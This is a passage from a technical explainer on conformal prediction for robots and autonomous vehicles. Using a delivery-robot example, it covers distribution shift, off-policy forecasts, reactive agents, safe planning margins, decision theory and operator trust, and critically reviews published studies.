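False alarms are also no longer limited. Suppose a threshold of 0.6 keeps false alarms to 10%, but catching 95% of failures requires a threshold of 0.4. The engineer must then give up one target or find a better score. Feldman and colleagues reduced false alarms by also comparing each state with states from safe flights, and they kept the guarantee on misses.

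Finally, even an alarm raised at the moment of failure satisfies the guarantee. To get earlier warnings, Feldman and colleagues suggest stopping runs when a crash looks imminent, or marking the state several steps before each failure. Earlier warnings will probably bring more false alarms, because the robot may pass through similar states in runs that end safely.

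## What happens when conditions, the policy or other agents change?

The guarantees described so far assume that the next run is exchangeable with the recorded ones. For the breakfast robot, at least five things can break this assumption. Winter may bring more ice, or a new route may include a steep hill. An engineer may install an updated policy. Pedestrians may learn that the robot always stops for them and begin to walk in front of it. A monitor that forecasts every second uses successive steps of one trip, where one bad forecast tends to follow another. Finally, the owner may change or cancel trips because of the interval.

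A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which prediction intervals are calibrated and those in which they are used. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on planning around other agents, lists changes in traffic density, road visibility, social norms and couplings between agents as possible causes. The available methods for handling a shift differ mainly in how much the engineer has to know about it.

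### A changed mix of situations

Take again the pooled 90% interval of 5.6 minutes either side of the prediction, which covers 99.5% of dry trips and 52% of icy ones. The engineer calibrated it when 20% of mornings were icy. If half the mornings in January are icy, coverage falls to

0.5 × 99.5% + 0.5 × 52% ≈ 76%.

The robot behaves on ice exactly as it did before, but it now meets ice more often.

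Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and co-workers introduced in 2019, corrects for this by giving each calibration run the weight

w(s) = (probability of starting state s now) / (probability of s during calibration).

As before, icy trips get a weight of 2.5 and dry trips 0.625. The correction Q is the smallest calibration score such that runs scoring Q or less hold at least a share 1 − δ of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new run, whose unknown score counts as infinite. If all weights are equal, this is the usual rank formula. With plenty of data, the January interval widens to 10.3 minutes either side and covers 90% of trips. The 90% is still an average, because the interval covers nearly every dry trip but only 80% of icy ones.

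The method assumes that the same starting state still leads to the same distribution of outcomes, so it cannot correct for worn tyres, which change that distribution. It also requires that every situation the robot now meets could have occurred during calibration, so weighting cannot account for ice if the log contains no driving on ice.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative as the weighted set. A common measure of it is (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 63 for 99 calibration trips, 20 of them icy. If only one of the 99 trips was icy and half of all mornings are icy now, the weight of an icy trip is about 50. A new icy trip then has a third of the total weight by itself, which exceeds δ = 0.1, so the interval is infinite.

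Engineers rarely know the ratio, so they have to estimate it. Gan and colleagues use a classifier trained to tell new states from calibration states. If the training data contain equal numbers of both and the classifier gives a state a 75% chance of being new, that state's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Errors in the weights reduce the guaranteed coverage by at most half their average size. Suppose the engineer expects 35% of January mornings to be icy and the true share is 50%. The guarantee drops by 15 percentage points, to 75%, although the actual coverage in this example would be 86%.

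Calibrating intervals separately for ice and dry ground doesn't require this ratio, so weighting is most useful when many features change at once and no simple grouping captures the change.

### Allowing for every nearby distribution

Robust calibration can be used when the new distribution isn't known in advance, just as nobody knows in October how icy January will be. It needs only a limit ε on how far the new distribution may be from the old one, and it widens the intervals enough to maintain coverage for every distribution within that distance.

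The simplest measure of a change in conditions is the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. If no probability changes by more than ε, an interval with coverage 1 − δ + ε under the old conditions has coverage of at least 1 − δ under the new ones. A rise in icy mornings from 20% to 25% is a distance of 0.05, so the engineer calibrates at 95% to guarantee 90% coverage. A rise to 50% is a distance of 0.3, which would require calibrating at 120%. This is impossible, so only an infinite interval can guarantee 90% coverage.

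Other measures of distance can still give a finite interval. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability/old probability) under the new distribution. For the January change it is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.223.

The engineer then looks for the calibration level c, above 1 − δ, that solves

(1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/c) + δ ln(δ/(1 − c)) = ε.

For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.223, c is 99.57%. Reaching this level takes at least 230 calibration runs, compared with 9 for an ordinary 90% interval. With plenty of data, the three approaches compare as follows in January:

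| Calibration | Interval | Coverage, dry | Coverage, icy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | ±5.6 min | 99.5% | 52% | 76% |
| Weighted | ±10.3 min | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Robust | ±18.4 min | 100% | 98% | 99% |

The robust interval is much wider than it needs to be for January because it also allows for worse changes of the same size, such as one that makes only the very slowest trips more common. The guarantee also depends on ε, which an engineer cannot learn from the old data. If the engineer sets ε too low, the guarantee no longer applies, but a very high ε makes the intervals too wide to use.

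### Adjusting the miss rate after each outcome

If a system makes many forecasts and soon learns whether each was right, it can correct itself without a model of the change. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, replaces the fixed miss rate δ with a working miss rate δ_t. After forecast t, the update is

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + η(δ − m_t),

where m_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and η is a small step size. With δ = 0.1 and η = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels nine hits.

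The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T forecasts, the working rate has changed by η × (Tδ − number of misses). It can never leave the range from −η to 1 + η, because the method returns an infinite interval when the rate falls below 0 and an empty one when it rises above 1. The measured miss rate therefore differs from δ by at most

(max(δ_1, 1 − δ_1) + η)/(ηT).

With a starting rate of 0.1, this is about 181/T, or less than two percentage points after 10,000 forecasts. At one forecast per second, that takes a little under three hours. The result holds for any sequence of outcomes, so it applies to successive steps of a single trip.

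However, the guarantee does not limit when the misses happen. Suppose the robot forecasts the positions of pedestrians and was calibrated on quiet paths, where its errors never exceeded 1 metre. It now repeatedly spends 90 seconds in the open, where errors stay below 0.3 metres, and then 10 seconds in a crowd, where they reach 2 metres:

| Part of the route | Forecasts | Misses | Working miss rate |
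|---|---|---|---|
| Open path | 90 | 0 | rises from 0.100 to 0.145 |
| Crowd | 10 | 10 | falls from 0.145 to 0.100 |

The cycle then repeats. The overall miss rate is exactly the guaranteed 10%, but every forecast in the crowd is wrong. The intervals are also narrowest when the robot enters the crowd, after 90 easy successes in a row. A larger step size would widen them faster in the crowd but also narrow them faster on the open path.

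*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes the same limitation in AdaptNC, a newer method that adjusts the nonconformity score as well as the threshold. Delay is also a problem, because a forecast of the whole trip's duration can be checked only once per trip. At one trip a day, checking 10,000 forecasts would take about 27 years.

### Forecasts for a policy that has not run yet

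An engineer wants to know how an updated policy will perform before installing it, but the log contains only runs of the old one. Statisticians call this an off-policy problem. Weighting the logged runs can solve it if the old policy chose its actions partly at random. For each recorded action, we divide the new policy's probability of taking it by the old policy's probability. The weight of a run is the product of these ratios over all its steps.

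This product becomes unusable over long horizons. Suppose the old policy takes the left or right path at each junction with equal probability, and the new one goes left 80% of the time. Each left turn multiplies a run's weight by 1.6, and each right turn multiplies it by 0.4. The effective sample size of 1,000 recorded runs is about 540 after two junctions, but only about two after 20, because a few runs then hold almost all the weight.

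Gan and colleagues therefore weight only short pieces of a run. They forecast the discounted return, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. The sum never ends, so no log contains its actual value. Their method replaces it with a pseudo-return:

G = r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k Z.

The pseudo-return combines the first k rewards from the log with Z, a random draw from a model of the new policy's return from the state reached at step k. With γ = 0.8, k = 3, rewards of 2, 1 and 2, and a draw of 6, the pseudo-return is 2 + 0.8 + 1.28 + 3.07 = 7.15.

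The rest of the method has three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of k-step pieces from the calibration data. The chance of drawing a piece is proportional to its weight, which combines the k action ratios with the ratio for its starting state.
2. Score each piece by the difference between its pseudo-return and the predicted average return, and build an interval from the ranked scores.
3. Repeat this 50 or 100 times, and keep the values that lie in enough of the intervals.

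Random draws also break up the sequence of neighbouring steps, which makes the sample approximately exchangeable. As the calibration data grow, coverage is at least

1 − δ − ½ × (average error in the weights) − √(2Lγ^k D),

where L is the highest probability density of the return and D measures how far the learned return distribution is from the true one. A larger k shrinks the last term because the model matters less, but it makes the weights harder to estimate. The bound can be weak. With perfect weights, γ = 0.8, k = 2, L = 0.2 and D = 0.1, it promises only 74% for a 90% target.

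Measured coverage was much better than that. In a simulated problem with two states, 400 recorded runs of 30 steps and a 90% target, the results for the new policy were:

| Recorded steps k | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 91% | 8.13 |
| 3 | 92% | 8.47 |
| 5 | 93% | 8.90 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.26 |

Gan and colleagues recommend k = 2 or 3. Raw quantiles from the learned return distribution covered too few returns. With a fixed horizon of 20 steps, their method had better coverage and narrower intervals than an earlier method by Daniele Foffano and co-workers that weights whole runs.

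These tests involved only small policy changes. In the two-state problem, the new policy changed one probability of moving between states from 0.4 to 0.5 and the other from 0.8 to 0.7. In a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the share of trained rather than random behaviour fell from 30% to 20%. Coverage in the two-state problem was almost the same when the policy did not change, so the experiment is weak evidence that the weights can handle a major update. Gan and colleagues also simulated very long runs to tune how many intervals a value must lie in, which an engineer with only a log can't do.

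The theory also requires the old policy to give every action some minimum probability in every state. Many deployed robots don't meet this requirement because they always take the action they rank highest. Their logs don't show what other actions would have led to, so an engineer has to run the new policy in a simulator or under supervision and calibrate the intervals on those runs.

### When someone acts on the interval

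Suppose the forecast for a trip on an icy morning is 25 to 45 minutes. The owner finds this too slow and fits winter tyres, and the trip takes 22 minutes. This falls outside the interval, although the forecast was useful and the outcome was good. If the forecast is then recalibrated on such trips, it predicts shorter times for icy mornings, and an owner who relies on it may not fit the tyres.

Automated systems can use the interval to trigger an intervention directly. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) studied a learned policy that sets the throttle of a simulated F-16. A "shield" predicts the airspeed over the next few steps, with a calibrated margin for error, and calculates the worst-case signal temporal logic (STL) robustness, which is the margin by which the aircraft would keep its speed rule. If the policy's throttle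 setting could break the rule, the shield chooses another.

In the hardest test, the aircraft had to stay within 2% of its target speed for the last five seconds, despite sensor noise, delays, a limited throttle, a different aerodynamic model and a sudden change of target. Each controller flew 20 runs:

| Controller | Runs that kept the rule |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 12 of 20 |
| Policy with a simple limit on throttle changes | 15 of 20 |
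| Policy with the conformal shield | 19 of 20 |

The shield very probably improved on the policy alone, but its advantage over the simple limit could be due to chance. Beirami and Islam conclude that the shield provides a strong probabilistic safety guarantee under distribution shift. Their results don't establish this, because they measured how often the aircraft kept the rule, not how often the intervals contained the airspeed. The calibration flights took place under normal conditions and without the shield. Beirami and Islam describe enlarging the margin to make it robust to changed conditions, but this step is optional in their algorithm.

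An engineer can restore exchangeability by recording runs of the policy and the shield together. But calibrating on those runs changes the margin, which changes when the shield intervenes, so the recorded runs are out of date again.

### Agents that react to the plan

The same circularity arises when other agents respond to the robot. Pedestrians walk differently in front of a car that leaves them a wide margin than in front of one that does not. It also arises when language models read each other's answers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) reports that coverage fell from the 90% target to about 74% when all of a model's peers gave the same wrong answer.

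Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, limit the damage by restricting how fast the plan may change. The car keeps a safety distance plus a radius r around the predicted path of a pedestrian. After driving many times with the current plan, it calculates the radius q that would have been sufficient, using a calibration-conditional guarantee. The radius for the next plan must then satisfy

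new r ≥ q + β × (largest change in the car's controls),

where β limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the controls. Since the change in controls depends on the new radius, they also assume that it is at most proportional to the change in r. With κ for the combined factor, the condition becomes new r ≥ q + κ|new r − r|. If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is

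new r = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

For example, a radius of 2 metres with q = 0.8 and κ = 0.5 shrinks to (0.8 + 1.0)/1.5 = 1.2 metres. Going straight to 0.8 metres would be risky, because q describes pedestrians who were reacting to a much more cautious car.

In a test with a simulated car and pedestrian, each new plan was run 1,000 times with a coverage target of 90%. The pedestrian moved away from the car, but the prediction model was deliberately built without this reaction. The robust rule kept coverage at the target while the radius settled near 0.78. A fixed radius of about 0.54, calibrated once, had coverage near zero. Recalibrating each time without the extra term also gave coverage near zero in the early rounds, but coverage recovered as the plan settled. Coverage fell so far partly because the simulated pedestrian had little randomness. Nearly every path deviated from the prediction by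 a similar distance, so a radius slightly too small missed almost all of them.

In a second test, a quadcopter flew among five others that had learned to avoid collisions. Reactions to its plan were small, and every method avoided all collisions. The robust rule reduced the radius from 8 metres to about 1 metre and kept measured coverage above 90%. The guarantee is weaker because Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calibrated a radius for each of the five neighbours and used the largest, which guarantees 90% coverage for each neighbour but only 50% for all five together. Calibrating on the largest error among the five in each run would guarantee 90% for all five together.

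The main assumption is that a small change in the plan causes only a small change in the reaction, which isn't always true of people. A pedestrian at a kerb may wait for a car approaching at 31 km/h and step out in front of one at 29. The engineer also needs a first radius already known to be safe and an estimate of β that is not too low. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove convergence of the radius only for κ below one third, though it also settled in the quadcopter test, where κ was 0.6.

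Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, skip the extra term and simply repeat the cycle of driving and recalibrating, with some smoothing between rounds, until the thresholds stop changing. Their simulated vehicles cross paths on the way to their goals. One version keeps the same prediction model throughout, and the other retrains it in every round:

| Vehicles | Allowed misses | Calibrated once | Repeated | Repeated with retraining |
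|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Three | 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

Ignoring reactions can therefore make intervals too wide as well as too narrow. With two vehicles, the overcautious one sometimes got stuck. It reached its goal safely in 90.5% of runs, compared with about 97% after repeated calibration.

The three-vehicle results are only partly reassuring. The table counts individual predictions, whereas the calibration was meant to keep at least 90% of whole runs free of misses at any given number of steps ahead. If the misses were spread over many runs, even a 7.1% miss rate would fall short of that target. The guarantee also applies only once the cycle has settled, which requires reactions to be weak enough that each round changes the behaviour less than the one before. With three vehicles, the version without retraining met the stopping rule after four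 rounds, but its thresholds started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

Both methods need many runs with each new plan, and neither helps with a driver who reacts unusually in the current run. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) describes a system that looks for such drivers while the car is moving. At each moment, the system compares the other vehicles' positions with its earlier predictions. If the error exceeds a calibrated threshold, it uses robust calibration to enlarge the prediction regions. The KL divergence for this calibration comes from a rule of thumb that errors grow when vehicles are close, by up to 25% at zero distance and 14% at 8 metres.

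Prashar tested this in a traffic simulator built from recorded driving, with a coverage target of 80%. The failure rate is the share of time the car spent in a collision or off the road:

| Method | Coverage | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70% | 22% |
| Correction after an unusual reaction | 77% | 16% |
| Constant worst-case margin | 93% | 24% |

The constant margin had by far the best coverage but the worst driving, because large regions on both sides often left the car no room on the road. The selective correction fell just short of the target, and its guarantee depends on how good the rule of thumb is. The test also provides little evidence about reactions, since Prashar created unusual behaviour mainly by changing the other vehicles' speeds by up to 20% and adding new vehicles nearby. The system also recognises an unusual driver only after a prediction about that driver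 has failed.

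## Can a system plan its actions with these intervals?

A planner can turn a calibrated region into a safety margin, but a margin that is too wide can make driving worse, as it did in Prashar's test.

### From a forecast to a safety margin

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, describe a planner for a robot or car among pedestrians. It works as follows:

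1. Record many pedestrian trajectories, and train a neural network on some of them to predict where each pedestrian will be at later steps.
2. On the other trajectories, measure the distance between predicted and actual positions for each number of steps ahead. For a task of H steps, calibrate each distance at miss rate δ/H, the Bonferroni correction. The result is an error radius C for each forecast.
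3. While driving, predict the pedestrians' next few positions. Then search for the cheapest sequence of controls that keeps the robot at least C plus the required clearance away from every predicted position.
4. Carry out only the first control, observe where everyone is now, and return to step 3.

Engineers call steps 3 and 4 model predictive control. For example, suppose the breakfast robot is following a pedestrian along a narrow path and must stay 2 metres behind. All positions are in metres from where the robot is now:

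| Seconds ahead | Predicted position of pedestrian | Calibrated error | Required clearance | Furthest allowed position of robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The pedestrian is predicted to move 2 metres between the first and third second, but the robot's limit moves only 0.4 metres because the forecast becomes less certain. Replanning recovers some of this space. If the pedestrian walks as predicted for a second, the next position is then only one second ahead, so its error is 0.4 metres instead of 1.1 and the robot may go to 5.6 metres instead of 4.9.

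The same method works for other safety rules of the form c(x, y) ≥ 0, where x is the robot's position and y the pedestrians' positions. The planner requires c(x, ŷ) ≥ L × C, where ŷ is the prediction and L is the most that c can change per metre of prediction error. When c measures a distance, L is 1.

### What the guarantee covers

By the theorem, the robot follows the rule at every step of the run with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee depends only on the one-step forecasts, because the robot makes a new plan after every step. Forecasts further ahead help it avoid dead ends.

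This guarantee is marginal, so the probability of safety could be well below 1 − δ at an unusually crowded crossing. The theorem also assumes that pedestrians do not react to the robot, and it doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach its goal.

Finally, it presupposes that the planner finds a feasible plan at every step. If the pedestrian suddenly turns round, the robot may be unable to brake in time to restore the margin. A run can break the rule only if a one-step forecast misses or the planner runs out of feasible plans, so

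P(violation) ≤ δ + P(no feasible plan at some step).

If the planner gets stuck in 10% of runs, a 95% guarantee falls to 85%. The engineer has to estimate separately how often the planner gets stuck, for example by running it in a simulator.

Lindemann and colleagues tested a simulated robot with three pedestrians, using a 95% target over 20 steps. The regions contained the pedestrians throughout 498 of 500 test runs, so the margins were wider than the target required. Replanning at every step reduced the average penalty for high speeds from 414 to 367, compared with a plan fixed at the start.

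They also tested a simulated car at a junction with four pedestrians. It broke the safety rule in one of 100 runs, while the target allowed five. However, unlike the planner in the theorem, this one could violate the margin when no feasible plan respected it, because the simple model of the car's motion did not match the simulator. They also calibrated for 30 steps although the runs lasted 60, which weakens a 95% guarantee to 90% for the whole run. They did not compare the planner with one that ignored prediction errors, so we don't know how many violations the regions prevented or how much they slowed the car.

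### Errors in the system's own motion

A robot's prediction of its own position can also be wrong. In *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues treat the case where the equations of motion are known and linear but random disturbances push the system off course. They split the motion into a planned path and a deviation, which a feedback controller keeps small. Conformal prediction then gives a bound on the largest deviation during the run, and the planner tightens its limits by that amount. If a car must stay within 1.5 metres of the lane's centre and the bound is 0.4 metres, the planned path has to stay within 1.1 metres of the centre.

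The guarantee is again marginal. The limits on the system's state and the limits on its controls each hold with probability at least 1 − δ, so both hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

Ma and colleagues train a neural network to predict the next state from the present state and action, without assuming that the equations are known. They apply the network repeatedly to predict a whole run, and calibrate the predictions on recorded runs to get an error bound for each step. The predicted state plus or minus this bound is the range of states the system could reach at that step. A starting state passes the check if none of these ranges includes an unsafe state.

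To turn such checks into a probability of safety, they test N new starting states. If a share v of them passes, the guaranteed probability is

(v − √(ln(2/β)/(2N))) × (1 − δ) × (1 − β),

where β allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. With their settings of N = 2,000, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this is at most 83%, even if every start passes.

The proof assumes coverage of at least 1 − δ from every individual starting state, which split conformal prediction cannot guarantee. Average coverage is nearly enough. If a share v of all starts would pass and at most a share δ of runs leave their predicted ranges, at least v − δ of runs are safe. For v = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, at least 80% of runs are safe, compared with at least 81% under the stronger assumption.

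Ma and colleagues also train the policy to pass the check. Besides the usual reward, the training favours small error bounds and predicted ranges that stay away from unsafe states. They gradually increase the number of steps that must be safe, and they recalibrate after training.

The method was compared with five other ways of training safe policies on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane and flying drones around obstacles. On the pole task, it guaranteed a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while no other method had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second). In runs much longer than could be verified, its policies rarely broke the rules and did about as well as the safest alternative or better.

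Safety sometimes reduced performance. In a simulated running task, two of the other methods earned more reward but had weaker safety guarantees. In the drone tasks, some competing policies had guarantees about as long as the new method's, but only because the drone had learned to stay nearly in place. A safety guarantee is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the task the system completed.

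### Limiting acceleration behind another car

The adaptive cruise control of Lee and colleagues calibrates how hard the car in front may brake. In their simulation, the gap to that car must be at least

20 metres + ½ × (own speed − speed of the car in front),

with speeds in metres per second. A car travelling 4 m/s faster than the one in front therefore needs a gap of 22 metres.

The method uses 10,000 recorded accelerations to calculate a braking rate q that the car in front should exceed in at most 2.2% of time steps. Every hundredth of a second, it finds the highest acceleration that would still satisfy the rule if the car in front braked at q. The cruise control then uses this limit or the acceleration it would otherwise apply, whichever is lower.

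The average q was 2.1 m/s². A worst-case design would assume braking at 8 m/s², the hardest possible in the simulation, so for the same gap and speeds the calibrated controller allows 5.9 m/s² more acceleration on average. This makes little difference to the following distance. At equal, steady speeds, the formula for the limit gives a gap of 20.01 metres for the calibrated controller and 20.04 metres for the worst-case design. Because the controller corrects itself 100 times a second, a few extra centimetres are enough to allow for much harder braking.

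Lee and colleagues report that 99.97% of 10,000 simulated ten-second drives met their safety criterion, compared with 52% when they left out the correction for unlucky calibration sets. A drive met the criterion if the gap stayed large enough in at least 80% of the tenth-of-a-second windows that began with a large enough gap, so these figures are not the shares of drives without a collision. An 80% guarantee for each tenth of a second provides very little assurance about the safety of a whole journey.

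The method also assumes that the accelerations of the car in front are independent from one hundredth of a second to the next, but real braking lasts longer. Braking at 5 m/s² for two seconds would exceed q for 200 steps in a row, and the simulated car could brake at only 2.9 m/s².

### Why a region can be the wrong basis for a decision

A prediction region for a pedestrian usually doesn't depend on where the robot is headed. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) argue that covering all outcomes at once is difficult and often unnecessary for a good decision. In one of their simulations, the predictor made mistakes about a pedestrian who was far away and not in the robot's path. An adaptive method then enlarged the prediction regions, which left the robot with nowhere to go.

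A region also doesn't account for how harmful a miss would be. The planner must guard against every outcome inside the region, including harmless ones, but need not guard against anything outside it, even a fatal collision. A miss rate of 5% counts near misses and deaths equally.

### Designing the set for the decision

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) defend prediction sets for risk-averse users, here meaning those who want the highest utility that can be guaranteed with probability at least 1 − δ. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the user. Financial analysts call this guaranteed utility "value at risk".

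If the user knows only the set and its average coverage, the best rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for δ below 0.5, no other rule has a better worst case over all distributions consistent with that coverage.

They also prove that a system can guarantee as much utility with well-designed prediction sets as it could by knowing the full distribution. The proof starts with the best possible policy and the utility it guarantees in each situation. The set for each situation contains all outcomes in which the policy's action achieves that utility. These sets contain the actual outcome with probability at least 1 − δ, and applying the worst-outcome rule to them guarantees at least as much utility as the original policy.

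The design of the set can change the decision. Suppose the robot can pass behind a pedestrian or wait, with these invented probabilities and utilities:

| Pedestrian | Probability | Utility of passing | Utility of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on | 82% | 10 | 4 |
| Turns back | 10% | −100 (collision) | 4 |
| Stops | 8% | 7 | 4 |

A 90% set built from the most likely outcomes contains "walks on" and "turns back", so the robot waits. The set that is best for value at risk also has 90% coverage, but it contains "walks on" and "stops". Passing has a utility of at least 7 for both of these outcomes, so the robot passes, with a 10% chance of a collision.

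Value at risk keeps outcomes that are irrelevant to the decision out of the set, but the user still ignores how bad the worst 10% of outcomes are. A user who maximised average utility would wait, because passing has an average utility of −1.24. With δ = 0.05, all three outcomes would be in the set and the robot would wait too. The user has to choose a δ smaller than the probability of any disaster they want to avoid.

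The method can also widen the gap between average coverage and coverage in the present situation. It maximises the average guaranteed utility, so it assigns less coverage to situations where extra coverage would greatly reduce utility. For the breakfast robot, the best solution might cover every dry trip but only half of the icy ones. Kiyani and colleagues say their theory extends to separate guarantees for chosen groups of situations, and a separate guarantee for icy trips would prevent this.

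The method was tested on chest X-rays and film recommendations. For the X-rays, the system had to choose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests. A policy that maximised average utility chose no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. Part of the problem was the underlying forecasts, which must have given these patients a probability of COVID-19 below 43%, because only then does choosing no action maximise average utility with the utilities in this test. At δ = 0.02, the new method chose no action for below 10% of patients with COVID-19, while average utility fell by less than 5%. For films, at δ = 0.05, the method made 75% fewer recommendations of films that the user would rate 1 or 2 out of 5, but average utility fell by 15%.

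The coverage guarantee requires exchangeable data, and the utilities must be known. The sets are optimal only if the predicted probabilities are correct. The algorithm checks each possible outcome, which is easy for four diagnoses but not for the continuous paths of several pedestrians. The theory covers a single decision, whereas a robot's current choice affects the situations it will face later.

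### Calibrating the decision directly

Lekeufack and colleagues do without prediction sets. Their controller has one setting, λ, that makes its decisions bolder or more cautious. After each step it observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ε is the permitted average loss and η is the step size. This is the same kind of update as in adaptive conformal inference, but it adjusts the decision instead of the miss rate. A prediction error that doesn't affect the loss leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged.

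The guarantee makes no assumption about how pedestrians move, but it does assume that a safe setting exists. If λ stays at or below some value λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps must be at most ε, whatever happens. The average loss after t steps is then at most

ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

Suppose the loss is 1 whenever the robot comes within a metre of a person and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.05, η = 0.05, K = 10 and a starting value 0.5 above λ_safe, the bound is 0.05 + 20/t. This allows close encounters in up to 25% of the first 100 steps and up to 7% of the first 1,000.

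*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) uses the same approach for several agents. It also assumes a safe setting, and each agent must be able to check its predictions against what happened.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested a simulated robot crossing a busy area among pedestrians recorded on video. The controller's target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person:

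| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Smallest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | yes | 0.2 m | 4.1 m |
| Adaptive prediction sets, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | yes, all three | 0.1–0.8 m | 4.6–5.2 m |
| Direct calibration, smallest step size | 20.0 s | yes | 0.6 m | 3.3 m |
| Direct calibration, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | no | 1.1–1.3 m | 3.6–4.0 m |
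| Always very cautious | never arrived | no | 2.3 m | 6.3 m |

With a large enough step size, direct calibration was faster and safer than prediction sets. The evidence comes from one video with one start and one goal, so it shows that prediction sets can freeze a robot but not how often they do.

The run with the smallest step size kept an average distance of 3.3 metres, well above the target, but still included a collision with a person. A limit on average loss does not prevent a rare disaster, because many uneventful steps can offset one collision. It is more useful when failures are frequent and minor. In a simulated factory, the controller adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt and kept failed grasps at or below the 5% target. It did about as well as a fixed speed chosen with full knowledge of the failure rates.

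The assumption of a safe setting is also doubtful in a crowd. When the prediction sets left the robot no route, it stood still and pedestrians sometimes ran into it. The pedestrians' movements were recorded, so they couldn't walk round the stationary robot as real pedestrians probably would.

For users who care about a single run, Lekeufack and colleagues describe a version that chooses λ in advance from n exchangeable runs. It picks the boldest setting whose average loss on those runs is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n, which keeps the expected loss in a new run at or below ε. For example, if the loss is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise, ε = 0.01 and n = 999, it picks the boldest setting with collisions in at most nine of the 999 runs. The engineer needs a simulator or similar data to find out what would have happened under each setting. The guarantee also requires that a more cautious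 setting never increases the loss. This condition fails if stopping in a crowd makes a robot more likely to be hit. None of their experiments tested this version.

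## What do the intervals add to operators' decisions and to a safety case?

An operator still has to decide whether the breakfast robot sets off, whether to watch it on the way and when to take over. A forecast helps only if it improves these decisions. Researchers have tested whether people decide better when they see a robot's rating of its own chances of success, or conformal prediction sets for images and text. None of the experiments described here showed people a calibrated interval for a robot's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about such intervals.

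### Robots that rate their own chances

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could steer the robot, let it drive itself or abort the task. Craters ended the task, and debris threw the self-driving robot off course. Everyone did some tasks without a confidence rating and some in which the screen rated the robot's confidence of reaching the goal from "very bad" to "very good". This rating came from 100 simulated runs for some participants and was random for others.

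Participants failed less often with the simulation-based ratings than without ratings. Conlon and colleagues report an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Their test statistic of 19.8 for 904 tasks implies a smaller value, √(19.8/904) = 0.15. The test treats all tasks as independent, although each participant did about eight, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value (below 0.0001) suggests.

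People who saw a rating also aborted more tasks, which may explain part of the drop in failures. Aborting was sometimes the right choice, because an aborted task earned 2 points, a failed one nothing and a success up to 5. Letting the robot drive was better only if it had more than a 40% chance of success.

A user can't apply that rule to a rating of "bad", because the rating compares the average gain above a threshold with the average loss below it, rather than giving a probability. A 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 45 give a ratio of 9/4.5 = 2. A 10% chance of gaining 90 points and a 90% chance of losing 5 give the same ratio. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists this ambiguity as a limitation of the measure. A calibrated probability of success would avoid it.

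The ratings changed how people used the robot more than how much they trusted it. Participants steered more themselves when the rating was "bad" or "very bad", but the slight rise in their trust was not statistically significant. The robot's driving affected trust far more, with trust about one standard deviation higher when the robot drove well than when it chose half its moves at random.

Participants also tended to follow the ratings whether or not they were accurate, so a miscalibrated forecast could lead people to hand over control when they should not.

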